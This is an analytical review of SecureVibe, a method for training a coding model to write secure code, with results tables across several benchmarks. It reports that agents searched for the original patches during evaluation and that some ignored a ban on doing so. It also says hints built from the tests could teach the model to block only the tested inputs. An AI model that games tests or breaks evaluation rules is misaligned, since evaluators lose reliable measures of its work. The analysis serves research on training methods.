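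In groups without a full success, SecureVibe's partial credit keeps training going, but only for function. If four attempts work but are vulnerable and four fail, the working attempts get an advantage of +1 and the failures −1, just as they would under a purely functional reward. GRPO rescales the rewards, so these advantages would be the same if vulnerable code earned 0 or 0.9.

### Most of the gain came from imitation

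The team measured each version of the model three times. The figures after ± show the spread between runs.

| Stage | PatchEval-Gen: FuncPass | SecPass | AutoBaxBench: FuncPass | SecPass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.3% ± 4.0 | 13.3% ± 1.5 | 33.7% ± 0.1 | 18.5% ± 1.0 |
| After imitation | 62.0% ± 1.0 | 12.7% ± 1.2 | 47.7% ± 2.7 | 32.2% ± 2.0 |
| Imitation, then rewards | 60.7% ± 3.5 | 14.0% ± 1.0 | 51.0% ± 0.8 | 33.9% ± 0.7 |
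| Imitation, then rewards and hints | 60.0% ± 2.7 | 15.3% ± 0.6 | 46.8% ± 0.6 | 32.9% ± 0.5 |

On AutoBaxBench, SecPass rose by 15.4 points. Imitation added 13.7 of those points, and reinforcement learning added the other 1.7, which is within the spread between runs. The mix of examples mattered, since two simpler sets reached only 24.1% and 27.9% after imitation.

FuncPass rose by more than SecPass in that last step, so working but vulnerable solutions also became more common, from 15.5% of tasks to 17.1%. The eight-attempt calculation predicts an increase, but this one is too small to confirm the prediction.

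On PatchEval-Gen, SecPass moved from 13.3% to 14.0%. With 100 tasks, that is less than one more secure solution per run.

Even these small gains may be inflated, because the model appears to have been tested on tasks it had already practiced during reinforcement learning. The team describes the evaluation tasks as held out, but their numbers, 100 in PatchEval-Gen and 420 in AutoBaxBench, exactly match those left over after imitation, which the appendix assigns to reinforcement learning. The imitation results don't have this problem.

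### Why the tasks from real projects barely moved

The team attributes this to the density of the reward. During training, about 30% of attempts on AutoBaxBench earned the full reward, compared with about 15% on PatchEval-Gen. The model attempted each task in a group of four tries. If every task had the same success rate, 24% of groups on AutoBaxBench and 52% on PatchEval-Gen would have no full success. The real shares are probably higher, because successes cluster on the easier tasks. So in at least half of the PatchEval-Gen groups, the reward could improve only the code's function, not its security.

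This is plausible, but the two sets differ in other ways that could also explain the result. PRECEPT, Guo and colleagues' method, is a useful comparison because it has no sparse reward in this sense. It revises a library of written security principles that the agent reads while it works, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On short Python tasks, the share of working code that was secure rose from about 80% to more than 97%, but on SusVibes, SecPass stayed at 6.9%.

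Guo and colleagues looked at 30 SusVibes tasks where the agent's code worked but was insecure. About half required knowing how the specific project enforces security, such as the permission rules of the Wagtail content-management system. Lessons were also hard to reuse, because 98% of the security problems found while revising the library each concerned only one task. Training with a reward would have the same difficulty, since what a model learns from one project's rules may not help with the next project.

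Faulty tests could explain a small part of the sparsity. PatchEval-Gen uses the original security tests. If these tests reject secure solutions as often as the human-written suites in the AuraForge comparison did (16.7%), correcting those rejections would raise the share of full successes only from 15% to about 18%.

### Learning from a copy that has hints

SecureVibe's other version adds a second source of feedback, which does not depend on any attempt succeeding. In Robert and Qader (2026), *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of the technique, it is called on-policy self-distillation. It works like this:

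1. The model attempts the task as usual.
2. A copy of the model receives the same task plus extra information, here a set of security hints. It writes nothing, but for each token in the attempt it gives the probabilities it would have assigned to every possible next token.
3. Training moves the model's own probabilities toward the copy's.

A common measure of the gap at each position is

$$D_n = \sum_v p_T(v) \log \frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

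where p_T(v) is the probability that the copy with hints gives to token v, and p_S(v) is the model's own. SecureVibe uses a related measure and adds it to the ordinary reward.

Suppose the model reaches the point in the item lookup where it must either join strings or use bound parameters. It gives joining strings a probability of 70% and bound parameters 30%, while the copy, which has read a hint about injection, gives them 10% and 90%. The gap between the two distributions is about 0.79, and training shifts probability toward bound parameters at that position. This would happen even if all the attempts joined strings and earned the same reward.

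GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the hints from the task, its weakness and its security tests. The team tried four levels of detail, each including the one before:

1. The type of weakness.
2. The property that must hold.
3. A way to check it.
4. Specific attack inputs and the correct response to each.

The first level barely improved security, but the fourth helped much more, so the team trained with the fourth. Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave agents written guidance. Without guidance, 27.5% of attempts introduced the vulnerability. General principles relevant to the weakness lowered this to 23.3%, a principle restated for the type of code lowered it to 16.7%, and guidance written for the specific task lowered it to 6.9%. Agents seem able to name weaknesses but have trouble connecting them to the code they are working on.

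However, hints written from the tests show the copy which inputs the tests will use, so the model could learn to block those inputs without fixing the underlying flaw.

On PatchEval-Gen, the version with hints had the highest SecPass, 15.3%, only 1.3 points above the version with rewards alone. It planned, defended and tested more often than the imitation-trained model on both sets of tasks, but on AutoBaxBench its SecPass was less than a point higher. The team reports that hints reduced FuncPass by 2.0 and 0.9 points compared with imitation, and suggests that the model concentrated too much on security. Both drops are within the spread between runs.

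On BaxBench, the version with rewards alone did better on SQL injection, cross-site scripting and access control, where more attempts had succeeded during training. The version with hints did better on file paths and file uploads, where the hints could be especially explicit.

### When hints backfire

Robert and Qader, who limit their review to mathematics, warn that the model may settle on a narrower range of reasoning and may come to rely on information it won't have later.

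The second danger is worse for agents, according to Su and colleagues, who tried self-distillation on agents that repair software and use simulated apps. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning and, in the worst case, worse than the untrained model. In one example, the agent learned to act as confidently as the copy without having the copy's information. The copy had a hint naming the right data source and finished the task in two steps. The trained agent, without the hint, also took two steps, but it queried the wrong source and submitted a variable it had never assigned.

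SecureVibe's agent did not fail in this way, perhaps because agents can more easily do without security hints. An agent can often tell from the code that a path needs checking, but it can't guess which of several data sources a user meant.

Su and colleagues propose putting the hint in the model's own prompt instead. When most attempts at a task fail, their method writes a short hint, has the model try again with it, and applies GRPO to the new attempts. This raised average scores, measured without hints, by 7% to 58% over GRPO alone. The method would also produce more full successes on security tasks, but the model might not keep writing the defense once the hint is gone. In their analysis, the hint usually determined a single step of a successful attempt, and nearly all the lasting benefit came from the other steps. In secure coding, that single step is probably the defense.

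### New weaknesses and ordinary bugs

BaxBench and SusVibes are fairer tests of SecureVibe because the team did not train on either. On BaxBench, training raised SecPass by up to 6.9 points, and the version trained with rewards alone did best. The version with hints did best on SusVibes.

The team also counted results on tasks whose CWE number did not appear in training. These are the numbers of solutions, converted from percentages:

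| Stage | SusVibes, 78 tasks: working | Working and secure | BaxBench, 140 tasks: working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16 | 6 | 44 | 15 |
| After imitation | 24 | 10 | 47 | 19 |
| Imitation, then rewards | 26 | 12 | 55 | 25 |
| Imitation, then rewards and hints | 30 | 15 | 56 | 19 |

The rise from 6 to 15 on SusVibes is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.012), and it can't come from memorizing the attack inputs in the training hints. But on BaxBench, hints produced nine more working solutions than imitation alone and no additional secure ones. A new CWE number also doesn't always mean a new kind of problem. Unsafe file upload, for example, counts as unseen, but the team notes that it resembles unsafe file paths, which were in the training data.

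Copying may have affected the SusVibes results. The team noticed agents often searching online for the original patches and prohibited such searches during evaluation. A prohibition may not be enough to stop them, since some agents in the AuraForge team's SusVibes runs ignored one.

The team also reports that its models have a smaller gap between FuncPass and SecPass on SusVibes than GPT-5.6 Sol does. This gap is a poor measure of security, because a model that solves no tasks has a gap of zero.

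Training did not reduce general coding ability. On SWE-bench Verified, which has no security tests, the original model solved 60.9% of issues. It solved 65.0% after imitation, 63.4% after rewards were added and 64.7% with hints as well. The improvement may have little to do with security, because the examples came from MiniMax M2.7, a stronger coding model that solves 73.8%. To check this, the team could have trained another copy of Qwen on MiniMax solutions chosen by functional tests alone.
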